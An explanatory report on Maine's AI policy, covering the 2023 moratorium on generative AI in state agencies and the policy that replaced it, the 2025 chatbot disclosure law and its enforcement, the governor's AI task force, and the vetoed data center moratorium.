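# Maine's AI policy: the 2023 agency moratorium, the 2025 chatbot disclosure law and what followed

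## The 2023 ban on generative AI in state agencies and the policy that replaced it

Maine has two main sets of rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The older set covers the state's own staff and dates from June 2023, when Maine stopped its executive agencies from using generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in existing data. The newer set is a 2025 law for businesses that use chatbots to deal with consumers.

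Four parts of state government make or enforce such rules. The Legislature passes statutes, and its bills are numbered with the prefix LD, for "legislative document", as in LD 1727. An ordinary law takes effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourns. The governor, Janet Mills, signs or vetoes bills and can issue executive orders, which direct the executive branch without a vote of lawmakers. The attorney general enforces consumer protection law against businesses. The Office of Information Technology, known as MaineIT, is responsible for technology inside the executive branch. According to MaineIT's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it serves about 11,000 executive branch employees across 15 cabinet-level departments, along with boards, commissions and smaller agencies. Title 5, chapter 163 of Maine's statutes gives MaineIT the power to write and enforce technology policy, which allowed the state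 to bar its agencies from using ChatGPT through a two-page memo, without a vote of lawmakers.

### The directive of June 21, 2023

MaineIT's memo *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023) took effect the day it came out and prohibited the "adoption or use" of generative AI for at least six months. The ban, called the agency moratorium in this report, applied to all state business and to any device connected to the state network. An employee would have violated it by drafting a state letter with ChatGPT on a phone at home, or by asking ChatGPT for a recipe on an office computer.

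MaineIT's reasons were mostly about security and data. Staff who type into a chatbot may disclose business or personal information, on purpose or by accident, and the tools' opacity makes it hard for an agency to judge the risk. The office also listed algorithmic bias, believable misinformation, malware and sophisticated phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or data). It conceded that the complete risk "remains unknown". Some of these dangers have little to do with whether state employees use AI, since criminals can use it to write better phishing emails either way.

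The directive covered large language models that write text, as well as software that generates images, music, computer code, simulated voices and art. A department could request a waiver through its account manager at MaineIT, though the directive set out no grounds for granting one. Chatbots that MaineIT had already approved stayed in use.

MaineIT addressed the moratorium to executive branch agencies, boards, commissions and authorities that use the state network, so it did not bind the Legislature, towns, local schools, businesses or private citizens. According to the Maine Office of Information Technology's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), the office also provides network support to the judicial branch, secretary of state, attorney general, auditor and treasurer. Read literally, the clause on connected devices could therefore cover a court clerk's computer. But the office issued the order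 only to executive agencies, and the better reading is that it did not cover the courts.

Many public bodies in Maine make their own technology choices. The Maine Turnpike Authority, which runs the toll highway, gets no regular support from MaineIT. Unlike the agencies under the 2023 ban, the public university system has adopted generative AI. Turman (2026), in *UMaine goes all in on AI amid upcoming layoffs and tech fears*, reported that the system signed a two-year contract in May 2026 to give faculty, staff and students access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities.

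### Was a pause necessary?

A month into the moratorium, the cybersecurity writer Dan Lohrmann interviewed Nathan Willigar, then the state's chief information security officer. In *Maine CISO on the State's Six-Month Generative AI 'Pause'*, Lohrmann (2023) knew of no other state that had done this. He worried that it could stifle innovation but also approved of the caution. Willigar explained that other AI software the state used took structured inputs and followed structured logic, whereas generative AI takes free-form input and develops its own logic, which makes its results harder to control. He therefore considered some of the risks "unknowable" at that point. MaineIT wanted time to follow federal guidance, work out safeguards and see what training staff would need.

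Lohrmann also asked how the directive differed from the state's ban on TikTok. Willigar answered that the TikTok ban was a tailored response to well-documented national security risks and to a new federal law that removed the app from federal devices. MaineIT knew much less about the risks of generative AI, and it paused use of the technology to find out what they were.

Brandon Pugh, who directed cybersecurity policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the moratorium would achieve much. In StateScoop's *Maine taps brakes on ChatGPT use*, Pugh accepted that there were privacy and security problems to work through but questioned "how much is going to be different in six months". Pugh argued that reputable guidance already existed, including a risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that a state could let employees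 use AI as long as they kept citizens' private information out of the tools.

Pugh was at least half right, because much of the guidance was available before the pause began. MaineIT had cited the NIST framework in the June directive, and the principles in the policy it eventually adopted follow that framework almost heading by heading. To apply the framework, Maine still needed a list of vetted tools, a way to request new ones, and rules about which data could go where, and these took more than a year to develop. The argument for a full ban in the meantime is that it is simple, while Pugh's alternative depends on thousands of employees correctly judging, every time, what counts as private information. Whether the risk of mistakes justified blocking harmless uses too is a matter of judgment, and Maine has published nothing showing how often staff made such mistakes or would have made them.

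### An attempt to legislate

MaineIT could lift its ban at any time. In November 2023, Sen. Nicole Grohoski, a Democrat, tried to put limits on government AI into state law instead. The Legislature considers only certain bills in the second year of its two-year term, and the Legislative Council, a panel of ten leaders from both parties, decides which ones to admit. Grohoski's allies argued that her bill was an emergency because problems built into government systems would become harder to correct the longer the state waited.

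The Legislative Council voted 4–6 against admitting the bill, with every Republican and two Democrats opposed (Othot, 2023, *Legislative Council Blocks Proposal to Prevent Advanced Artificial Intelligence from Interfering with State Decisions*). The bill would have barred state agencies from using advanced AI in any decision-making process until safeguards against illegal or unethical results were in place. After that, people affected by an AI-assisted decision would have had accessible and affordable ways to understand it, have it reviewed and appeal it.

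The opponents had different objections. Sen. Lisa Keim, a Republican, wanted the state to settle basic online privacy first and hoped that someone would bring back an AI bill, "because it's really needed". Rep. Amy Arata, also a Republican, thought a small state government could not handle something so complex without spending substantial tax dollars. Of the two objections, only Arata's is a reason never to legislate. The vote decided only that lawmakers would not debate the bill in the coming session.

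### From moratorium to policy

Willigar had told Lohrmann that the review would fit within six months unless it needed more time. It did, and MaineIT extended the moratorium by three months, into March 2024. The official account of this period comes from the Maine AI Task Force (2025), a panel that Mills created in December 2024 to advise on AI across the state. In the October 2025 draft of its final report, the panel wrote that officials had assessed security and privacy threats, examined bias and ethical issues and surveyed federal guidance, but it did not include their findings. This work led "by early 2024" to guiding principles and an acceptable use policy.

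Those dates are hard to reconcile with the policy itself. The Maine Office of Information Technology (MaineIT) first issued its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* on July 19, 2024, with a clause superseding the moratorium. That leaves a gap of almost four months. The ban may have lapsed in March, with agencies then working under some earlier version of the principles. Or MaineIT may have kept applying the moratorium until July, in which case it lasted almost thirteen months rather than nine. The superseding clause suggests the second explanation, since there would be little point in replacing a ban that had already expired. But it isn't conclusive, and the Task Force did not explain the gap.

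### What the policy allows

MaineIT revised the policy on February 28, 2025, but the new version still prohibits generative AI tools by default. Employees may use one only if both the tool and the intended use appear on an internal list that MaineIT maintains. They can email a request to have other tools or uses considered.

The central safeguard for approved tools is the human in the loop, the rule that a person must review what an AI tool produces before anyone uses it. The reviewer has to check at least accuracy, appropriateness, privacy and security, and should be senior enough for the content in question. If a tool produces a large batch of outputs, an agency expert can vet a statistical sample. Even after review, some uses stay off the table. Staff may not:

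- treat AI output as their only source
- issue it wholesale as a policy, bill or regulation
- use it to arrive at a final decision
- use it to impersonate a person or organization

The data rules depend on the state's color-coded sensitivity labels. Staff may not enter legally protected information labeled amber or red into any generative AI tool, nor anything exempt from release under Maine's public records law, the Freedom of Access Act. Buying a private tool with its own protected storage therefore does not by itself allow an agency to enter confidential files. Staff may not enter any non-public data into tools open to the general public, which also excludes data in the less sensitive green category. They also may not enter copyrighted or proprietary material.

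Suppose a communications officer wants a chatbot's help with a press release about a new grant program. The officer first checks that the internal list covers both the chatbot and this kind of writing. If the chatbot is a public tool, the officer registers with a state email address, opts out of data sharing and turns off the chat history. The prompt can contain public facts about the program but not applicants' details or paragraphs pasted from a news article. A suitable person at the agency then vets the draft. Because the release is an external document, the policy recommends a note, perhaps in a footnote or header, that AI contributed to it, but the agency decides whether to include one.

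An email to a colleague about the same program would need the same approved tool, care with data and human check. The recommendation about disclosure would not apply, because it covers only external documents. Maine's 2025 chatbot law goes further for businesses, requiring disclosure in some circumstances.

Software that MaineIT approved earlier stays approved when an update adds a generative feature, unless the state's information or security chief withdraws the approval. This is a weakness in the approved list because makers of ordinary office software now routinely add such features, which can reach state computers without the vetting a new product would get. The policy partly compensates by requiring a review of existing tools at least once a year and requiring agency managers to report relevant changes.

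The revised policy also resolves the earlier question about the courts, at least for equipment, by covering technology in other branches that relies on the state's wide area network. Employees who break the rules face discipline up to dismissal, and contractors can lose access to state systems. Vendors that build technology for the executive branch must declare any use of generative AI and undergo a risk assessment. These rules cover dealings among MaineIT, agencies and suppliers. A resident who suspects that a chatbot shaped a benefits decision has no right under the policy to find out or to appeal. Grohoski's bill would have provided those rights.

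### How much agencies use AI now

There are no public figures on how many state employees use generative AI, how often, or for what. The list of approved tools is internal. In its draft report, the Maine AI Task Force described current uses only in broad terms: automating some administrative tasks, retrieving information, and supporting decisions in areas such as budgeting, contracting and data analysis. It recommended that Maine publish which AI tools the government uses, for what purposes and with what safeguards, possibly in a public registry that includes any evaluations.

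The Maine Office of Information Technology (MaineIT) has been adding AI capacity, though it is hard to tell how much. In 2024 it secured a Harvard fellow to explore advanced AI and plan how to bring it into state operations. The governor's order creating the task force reserved an advisory seat for the director of an AI Center of Excellence at MaineIT, but nobody with that title appears in the draft report's list of members. The task force also wanted every state employee trained to use AI safely. According to 2026 testimony to the Maine Legislature, the governor's budget requested $2,008,000 through MaineIT for AI training and better management of state data combined. The request does not show how many employees have since been trained.

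The annual report that MaineIT published in February 2026 gives no figures for generative AI, though it includes many others, such as 11,387 devices running Windows 11, 2,295 software requests and more than 800 copiers.

MaineIT has not published an evaluation of the agency moratorium either. A useful one would need to establish how many employees were using these tools before June 2023, how many waivers the office granted, and whether the ban prevented any loss of data or only led people to use chatbots on their own phones. The extent of earlier use was already unclear when StateScoop covered the directive in its first days, as a MaineIT spokesperson did not say whether any agency had started using generative AI.

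## The 2025 law on chatbots that could pass for human

Maine lets state agencies choose whether to disclose their use of AI, but its 2025 chatbot disclosure law requires some businesses to do so. A business that uses software to talk with consumers must tell them they are not dealing with a person if they might reasonably think otherwise. The law began as LD 1727, became chapter 294 of the 2025 public laws, and is now section 1500-DD of Title 10 of the Maine statutes. It was first numbered 1500-Y, so a reference to that section may mean the same law.

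### What the law requires

The one-sentence rule in the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" for trade and commerce with a consumer in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a human being. The exception is when the consumer gets clear and conspicuous notice that they are not dealing with a human. Most of the terms in the rule affect who has to comply.

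Section 1500-DD does not define **"person"**, but a violation falls under Maine's general consumer protection statute, the Unfair Trade Practices Act, which does. The definition in the Maine Legislature's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2025) covers individuals, companies, partnerships, associations and any other legal entity. There is no minimum size, so a potter who sells mugs online has the same duty as a national bank. The duty falls on whoever uses the bot to deal with consumers, which would normally be the business rather than the company that built the software. Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a client alert from a law firm with offices in Maine, advises businesses to agree with their web developers on who is responsible for compliance.

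The law applies to chatbots and "any other computer technology." It defines a chatbot as any application, web interface or program that simulates human conversation through text or sound. The definition does not mention machine learning, so it covers old bots that follow a fixed script as well as those built on large language models. The phrase "any other computer technology" extends the rule to tools outside that definition, perhaps including video avatars. The official summary of the law in the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2025) omits this phrase and the requirement that notice be clear and conspicuous, but businesses are bound by the statute, which contains both.

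The law takes its definition of **trade and commerce** from the Unfair Trade Practices Act. The definition includes advertising and offering things for sale, so a business can break the law before anyone has bought anything. It also includes trade that affects the people of Maine "directly or indirectly", so it covers out-of-state companies that sell to them.

Neither the chatbot law nor the Unfair Trade Practices Act defines "consumer." The Unfair Trade Practices Act lets private buyers sue only over purchases made mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and a court might apply the same limit to the chatbot law. If it did, the law wouldn't cover a bot that negotiates with a restaurant's purchasing manager.

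A business has to give notice only where a reasonable consumer might mistake its bot for a human. This duty can apply even if nobody was actually misled, and the business's intentions don't matter at this stage. A mistake by one unusually trusting customer does not create a violation. Verrill expects many companies to disclose in every case anyway, since adding a line of text is easier than dealing with a wrong guess about what customers believe.

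The Legislature did not define "clear and conspicuous notice" or set any wording, timing or schedule of reminders. Verrill expects courts to borrow from contract law on privacy notices. On that view, written notice should be at least as large as the text around it and visible without scrolling through a pop-up box, and an outbound call should open with the disclosure. The notice has to convey that the consumer is not dealing with a human. "Automated assistant" probably does that, but "virtual assistant" is riskier because some remote office workers use the same title.

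### Applying the test

An online shop might name its chatbot "Emma", give her a photograph and add a pause while she appears to type. Many customers would assume that Emma works there, so the shop must tell them that she isn't a person. A line at the top of the chat window would be enough, but a sentence buried in the terms of use would not. The shop probably wouldn't need a notice if it had called the bot BootBot and given it a robot icon.

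A recorded phone menu that tells callers to press 1 for billing needs no notice either, because callers know what it is and it hardly simulates a conversation. CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law* interprets the statute more broadly, as covering pre-recorded messages. That interpretation can be right for a recording designed to sound like a live caller, with pauses and a "can you hear me?", but not for every menu.

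A voice agent that takes pizza orders is a clearer case than Emma. People who phone a restaurant expect to reach a person, and they have no screen that could show a label. The agent should say it is automated before it takes the order.

It is harder to say how the law applies to companion apps, which offer open-ended conversation with an invented character. Selling subscriptions is trade and commerce, but an adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI friend knows that the friend is software, so section 1500-DD requires no disclosure, however attached the user becomes. It would require disclosure if a dating service filled its listings with bots posing as members, and it might if a companion app told a user who asked that it was a real person. In the second case, the company would argue that its notice at sign-up was enough, and a court would have to decide because the law has no rule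 on reminders. Lawmakers took up chatbots for therapy and for children in separate bills in 2026.

### How LD 1727 passed

Rep. Amy Kuhn, a Democrat from Falmouth, sponsored the bill, which would not ban anything. In *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 1727*, given at the committee hearing on April 30, 2025, Kuhn (2025) argued that bots that act human can steer people toward purchases and win more trust than they deserve. Kuhn reasoned that people who know they are talking to a computer can be more skeptical of what it tells them.

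Some of Kuhn's examples support the bill better than others. One was a Reuters report that chatbots had helped raise American online sales by 4% over the 2024 holiday season, which suggests that bots can sell but not that customers mistook them for people. Another was a Wendy's drive-through bot that, by Kuhn's account, recorded customers' apparent age, weight and height to tailor later visits. With a notice, drivers would know that the voice is a machine, but the company could still collect the data. Kuhn also raised people's reliance on chatbots for therapy, which can cause serious harm even when users know they are typing to software.

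Two other people submitted testimony, and they disagreed about timing. Rep. Daniel Sayre sat on the governor's AI task force, which was due to report that October. In *Testimony of Rep. Daniel Sayre in support of LD 1727* (2025), he argued that waiting for the report would gain nothing. He predicted that the task force would very likely identify undisclosed bots as a problem and recommend action, but said it had too broad a job and too little time to draft anything as specific as the bill already in front of the committee.

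Dan Demeritt, who directs the trade association for Maine's health insurers, took no position on the bill but thought it "premature" to pass AI legislation while the task force was still studying the subject. In *Testimony Neither for Nor Against LD 1727*, Demeritt (2025) pointed out that a working group on health care had only just formed, and said health plans would never intend to pass off a chatbot or an automated phone system as a person.

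Sayre had the stronger argument. LD 1727 required only a one-sentence notice from businesses, and Demeritt did not identify anything the task force might learn that would make the notice a bad idea. Demeritt's objection would be more convincing against a complicated bill that the task force's findings might soon contradict. The task force's recommendations came out after the law had taken effect, so waiting for them would have delayed the rule into 2026.

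The committee unanimously endorsed an amended bill on May 8, according to Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers*. The announcement does not describe how Committee Amendment H-544 changed the wording. The amendment did not alter the basic design, because Kuhn's testimony eight days earlier already described the reasonable-belief trigger, the clear and conspicuous notice and enforcement through the Unfair Trade Practices Act.

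The House put the bill on the consent calendar, the list for uncontested bills, on June 9, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act To Ensure Transparency In Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both chambers adopted the amendment that day and gave final approval on June 10. Governor Mills signed the bill on June 12. It had some bipartisan support, with five Democrats and one Republican, Rep. Jennifer Poirier, listed as sponsors in BillTrack50's *An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That month Mills also signed another Kuhn bill, which extended Maine's "revenge porn" statute to AI-generated intimate images, according to Maine House Democrats' *Governor signs Kuhn legislation to protect Mainers from deceptive artificial intelligence*.

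### The effective date

The law took effect on September 24, 2025. The Maine Legislature's *Legislative Digest of Bills and Summaries of Enacted Laws* (2025) gives that date for all non-emergency laws of the special session, which adjourned on June 25. Emergency laws can take effect sooner, but the digest lists LD 1727 as "Enacted" rather than "Emergency Enacted", the label it uses for emergency laws.

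Sources disagree on when the law took effect. Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, correctly gives September 24. CompliancePoint gives September 23, which is the ninetieth day after adjournment, but new laws take effect the day after that. Ungovr, a website that summarizes AI rules, gives September 16. That would be correct if the Legislature had adjourned on June 17, so the error may come from an early guess about when the session would end. The difference matters only for chats in those few days.

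### Enforcement by the attorney general

Section 1500-DD contains no penalties of its own. The remedies come from the Unfair Trade Practices Act. Section 207 of that act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the attorney general can enforce the ban in several ways.

Under section 209, the attorney general can ask a court to order a business to stop a practice and return money to anyone who lost it as a result. The state must normally give the business ten days' warning and a chance to discuss it first. Before suing, the attorney general can demand documents and testimony, which in a chatbot case could include the chat logs. Instead of suing, the office can accept a written promise to stop, which it files in court.

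Fines are harder to obtain. A court can impose up to $10,000 for each intentional violation, but the attorney general must prove that the conduct was both intentional and unfair or deceptive. This burden applies even when another statute, such as section 1500-DD, declares its own violation an unfair trade practice. A missing notice alone should therefore be enough for an injunction, but not for a fine.

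How much this protects businesses depends on what "intentional" means. The act applies the word to the conduct. On that reading, the state would have to show that the shop meant to run Emma without a notice, but not that it meant to fool anyone. A shop that honestly thought its small gray label was enough would argue that the state must prove it meant to fool people. Proving deception should be easier, since section 1500-DD covers a bot only if it might mislead a reasonable consumer.

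Verrill and CompliancePoint both put the maximum penalty at $1,000. The figure in section 209 is $10,000.

The act exempts conduct that a regulator or another law authorizes, but health insurers and other regulated companies have to show that the authorization covers the specific activity. A license to sell insurance, for example, would not by itself permit an unlabeled chatbot.

### Can a customer sue?

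Under section 213, customers can sue only if they bought or leased something mainly for personal, family or household use and lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Someone who feels foolish on learning that Emma is a chatbot but buys nothing has no claim, and neither does someone who buys boots on Emma's advice and gets exactly the boots described. The loss requirement applies even to a customer who wants only a court order to stop the practice.

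A customer who did lose money still has to connect the loss to the failure to disclose the bot. If Emma promises free returns and the shop then refuses to honor the promise, the customer loses money because of a false promise, which a human clerk could also have made. The better claim is ordinary deception. AGG's *AI Chatbot Compliance*, a law firm's guide for businesses, treats what a website's chatbot tells customers as the company's own statements, so the customer wouldn't need section 1500-DD. The chatbot law adds most when the customer bought because the bot seemed human, for example when a lonely customer kept paying for what seemed to be a human adviser.

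Anyone with a claim for damages must send a written demand at least 30 days before suing. A customer who proves a violation recovers reasonable attorney's fees, which matters when the loss is as small as a $90 pair of boots. A permanent injunction won by the attorney general counts as initial evidence in the customer's favor. A business cannot use its terms of service to make customers waive their rights under the act.

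### What 500 undisclosed chats could cost

Suppose the shop runs its chatbot, Emma, without a notice for a month, and the bot handles 500 chats. The act does not specify whether each chat is a violation or the decision to run the bot is a single violation, so the maximum fine could be for one violation or for 500.

| What the court finds | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| The shop did not act intentionally | $0 |
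| One intentional violation: the decision to run the bot unlabeled | $10,000 |
| 100 intentional violations: the shop ignored a warning after chat 400 | $1,000,000 |
| 500 intentional violations: one per chat | $5,000,000 |

These are maximums, and a court can set a much smaller sum for each violation. The shop might also have to repay customers and cover the state's costs, whichever row applies. If it kept running Emma unlabeled after a court had ordered it to stop, each breach of the order could cost up to another $10,000. Section 209 does not repeat the requirement to prove intent for these breaches.

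The situation in the third row is probably the most realistic route to a large fine. Once a shop has been warned, it can hardly call the missing notice an oversight, and the state no longer has to reconstruct what the shop knew.

### How California and Utah differ

*State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a legal analysis, uses Maine as its example of the baseline state approach, which requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is not human if people could mistake it for one. States differ on how, when and how often businesses must make this disclosure.

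California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It applies only online, and a violation requires intent to mislead a person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Maine's law requires intent only for fines and also covers telephone bots, so PlainStamp's compliance page, *Maine Chatbot Disclosure Act (10 MRS § 1500-DD)*, is misleading when it describes the law as mirroring California's in substance. California's law does cover elections, which Maine's covers only when trade is involved.

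Utah's general rule for consumer transactions, revised in 2025, requires a business to disclose its AI when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person. In certain high-risk conversations, licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked. The Maine shop has to label Emma from the start, while a Utah shop could wait until a customer asks. Utah's rule is easier to apply because a business can tell whether a customer has asked. But it gives the least help to the customers who are most thoroughly fooled, because they have no reason to ask.

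### Has the law changed anything?

Kuhn's case depended on people behaving differently once they know they are talking to a machine, but Kuhn cited no study of this. A field experiment published in *Marketing Science* in 2019 provides some evidence. Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. The undisclosed bot sold as well as proficient workers. When it identified itself as a bot at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

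So a notice can greatly change behavior, at least on a sales call, which is why a business might prefer not to give one. It is less clear whether the customers were better off, since some may have turned down an offer that suited them. The result is also several years old, and people who now use chatbots every day may react less strongly.

No known study has measured how many Maine businesses added notices after September 2025 or how their customers responded, and no enforcement case under section 1500-DD was publicly known as of December 2026. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* on the amended bill predicted a "minimal number" of new court cases and provided no extra money for the courts. The lack of known cases could mean that businesses are complying, that nobody is checking, or that the attorney general's office has resolved complaints by phone.

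## The Governor's AI task force, the South Portland chip plant and the data center veto

The Maine AI Task Force, which Rep. Daniel Sayre told lawmakers not to wait for, covered much more than chatbots. Governor Janet Mills created it by executive order on December 20, 2024, and directed it to prepare Maine's economy and workforce for AI, protect residents from harmful uses, and find promising uses in state agencies, towns and other public bodies. About half the states had similar panels by then, but the task force noted in its October 2025 draft report that most of them looked only at state government.

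Jobs were a large part of the reason for the order, in which Mills cited an estimate that up to a fifth of American jobs are "highly exposed" to AI. The news report *Gov. Mills establishes task force to study potential impact of AI* (2024) described people in those jobs as particularly vulnerable to change. The order's own definition is more balanced, covering jobs in which AI could help people perform better as well as those in which it could displace them.

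### How the task force worked

The 21 members were nine officials from state agencies and public institutions, four legislators, two from each party, and eight others from organizations such as L.L.Bean and the ACLU of Maine. They included Sayre and Sen. Nicole Grohoski, whose 2023 bill on government AI never reached debate. The co-chairs were David Daigler, president of the Maine Community College System, and Mary Dickinson, chief scientific officer of the Jackson Laboratory, a biomedical research institute.

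The task force had no budget of its own. Members served without pay, and the governor's policy office and MaineIT supplied the staff. The task force held 12 meetings between January and October 2025, while six smaller groups worked on the economy, workforce, education, health care, AI-related harms and the public sector. Mills's order exempted its records from the Freedom of Access Act, but the task force opened its meetings to the public and posted recordings.

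Few residents took part. A spring survey drew 65 responses, and a call for comments on the draft recommendations drew 48. Nearly three quarters of survey respondents called themselves very familiar with AI, and just under half used it daily, so their answers don't reliably show what Mainers in general think.

The task force released its final report in late October 2025. *Task Force Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence in Maine*, from the Office of Governor Janet Mills, puts the number of recommendations at 34, while press reports said 33. The lower number is probably right, because the draft lists 33 and reporters found the same number in the final version. The governor's office did not explain the difference.

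### What the task force recommended

Some of the draft's recommendations are fairly concrete, but none has a cost estimate, and most assign the work to "the State" without naming an agency. The task force suggested paying for the work with a mix of state, federal, business and philanthropic money.

For the economy, the task force wanted Maine to produce public datasets that companies could use to train AI. Personal details would be removed, and someone would be responsible for keeping the datasets current. The task force also wanted the state to forecast how much electricity AI would require and to write a "playbook" for responding to data center proposals.

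On the **workforce**, the task force pointed out that some of Maine's programs for laid-off workers assume that job losses happen in one place. That suits a mill closure, which can put hundreds of people in one town out of work. AI might instead eliminate a few bookkeeping jobs in every county, with no single layoff large enough to attract attention. The task force therefore proposed tracking the labor market more closely and organizing retraining by occupation. It also wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI. Sam Boss of the Maine AFL-CIO, a task force member, told Mainebiz that workers often have the best sense of what the changes look like in practice.

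In **education**, the proposals included AI training for every educator, AI literacy for every graduating student, and trials of AI tools in districts with fewer resources. The trials would follow the example of Iowa and Louisiana, which supply AI reading tools to public elementary schools at little or no cost to districts. The Maine Department of Education would do much of this work. Its *Governor's AI Task Force Education Recommendations Prioritize Innovation, Safety, and Student Well-Being* (2025) welcomed the recommendations and pointed to the department's existing AI Guidance Toolkit and training, but announced no new program or money.

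The main **health care** proposal was to make Maine a testing ground for AI in rural medicine. Developers have trained many medical AI tools on data from large city hospitals, so the tools may work less well for Maine's older, rural patients. Larger health systems would help small hospitals test tools, as in a partnership that Duke University runs. Maine would have to settle a legal question before it could approve some of these tools, because its licensing statutes were written for human providers.

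For **government**, the task force recommended that each cabinet agency write an AI plan and that the state buy technology faster. A project can now take more than a year to go from idea to signed contract, and by then a better AI tool may be available. None of the 33 recommendations would give residents the right to appeal an AI-assisted decision, a right that Grohoski's bill had proposed.

On **consumer protection**, the task force called for quick action against AI-generated deception in elections and commerce, and against AI impersonation. It also proposed a public campaign through libraries, banks and clinics to teach people to recognize AI.

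The task force agreed with Sayre that undisclosed chatbots were a problem, but it cited the chatbot disclosure law as work already begun and proposed no new rule. There is no way to know whether it would have recommended one if the Legislature had waited.

### How much of it Maine has carried out

The recommendation on data centers led to the most visible action, though the political climate was very different from when the task force wrote it. Progress on the other recommendations is harder to establish. Citizen Portal's *Committee reviews AI task-force recommendations* (2026), a machine-written summary of a legislative meeting, reported that a committee looked at two budget proposals on March 3, 2026, one for one-time funding to train state employees and the other for a new position to coordinate work on the recommendations. The summary does not include the outcome.

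In 2026 lawmakers also took up bills on chatbots for therapy and for children, although the task force had suggested studying health care and child protection before regulating them. By December 2026 there was no clear evidence that Maine had started the public literacy campaign, the rural health initiative or the registry of AI tools in state government.

### The Texas Instruments plant in South Portland

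Maine makes computer chips, but not the kind used to train AI models. Texas Instruments (TI), a Dallas company, makes chips on silicon wafers at a factory, or fab, at 5 Foden Road in South Portland. A sponsored company profile in Mainebiz's *Stuff Made in Maine 2018* dates the plant to 1997 and calls it MaineFab. National Semiconductor opened the plant, and TI acquired it by buying the company in 2011.

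According to the profile, TI makes analog chips and embedded processors, with a focus on cars and industrial equipment. Analog chips handle quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage, temperature or sound. One might keep the voltage from a car battery steady or help turn a sensor's reading into numbers. An embedded processor is a small computer inside a product such as a thermostat. The processors that train AI models are digital chips with billions of transistors that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. AI servers also need analog chips to manage their power, but so does almost every other electronic device, so this need doesn't make the South Portland plant an AI facility.

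In June 2025, TI announced plans to invest more than $60 billion in American chipmaking, at sites in Texas and Utah rather than Maine. Its federal award under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes domestic chip production, also supports fabs in those two states. Texas Instruments' *Sherman, Texas* describes a $40 billion site with room for four fabs and 3,000 TI jobs, where the first fab began production in December 2025.

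Wafer size helps explain why TI prefers to build new plants. Its Sherman fabs use 300-millimeter wafers, while South Portland uses 200-millimeter wafers. The larger wafer has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the area, which fits TI's statement, in Evertiq's *Second TI analog wafer fab coming to Texas*, that a larger wafer produces more than twice as many analog chips.

Manufacturers can sell the same analog chip for many years and often keep older fabs running, so the Maine plant is not necessarily in trouble. As of December 2026, no plan to close or expand it was publicly known. The 2018 profile puts TI's worldwide workforce at about 30,000 but gives no number for South Portland. The city has a second chip plant, a former Fairchild Semiconductor factory that Diodes Incorporated bought in 2022.

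### The bill to pause large data centers

Data centers, which house the computers that store data and run AI models, give Maine a more direct stake in the AI boom. Developers had proposed several in the state by early 2026. JD Supra's *Data Center Deployment in Maine* describes a plan announced in October 2025 for the former Loring Air Force Base, near the Canadian border, and a 24-megawatt project in Lewiston, which the city council rejected that December. Another developer wanted to build one in a closed paper mill in Jay, in western Maine.

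Rep. Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport, introduced LD 307 on February 5, 2026. *Testimony of Representative Melanie Sachs introducing LD 307* (Sachs, 2026) describes a proposal for a council on data centers, and the bill's title did not mention a pause. The state's Department of Energy Resources supported that version in *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee* (Colan, 2026). The department's support in February therefore does not show that it backed the moratorium.

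The committee added the pause in March. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications for, or approving, data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more before November 1, 2027. That load would supply roughly 24,000 homes using 600 kilowatt-hours a month each. The definition of a data center did not mention AI, so the pause would also have applied to large facilities for ordinary cloud storage. A 14-member council would have studied the effects on electricity rates, the grid and the environment and reported by February 1, 2027, at a cost to the state of $95,000. The Legislature would then have had nine months to pass permanent rules before the pause ended.

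A rival version would have let some projects through. Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* kept the same threshold and end date, but a developer could ask the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity companies, for an exemption. The developer would have needed:

- control of the site before the law took effect
- a connection agreement or written confirmation from the utility that enough power was available without upgrades at other customers' expense
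- the ability to finance and build the project promptly
- proof that the project would not materially harm local water supplies or raise other customers' costs for power delivery or natural gas

Reviewing these requests would have cost another $201,608. Amendment B also added together the demand of neighboring parcels under common control when applying the 20-megawatt threshold. Amendment A had no such rule, so a developer might have tried to avoid the pause by splitting a 30-megawatt project into two smaller ones.

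The Legislature chose the version without exemptions. According to the Sun Journal, the House enacted it 79–62 on April 14, and the Senate followed that evening, 21–13. It would have been the country's first statewide pause on large data centers.

### Why Mills vetoed it

Mills vetoed the data center moratorium bill on April 24, but she would have signed it if it had exempted the project in Jay. In her office's statement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states.

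The Androscoggin Mill in Jay closed in 2023, three years after a boiler explosion. It made up about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed. Mills expected the $550 million data center to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She also argued that reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment would avoid the harms that worried lawmakers. The town government, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to her in support.

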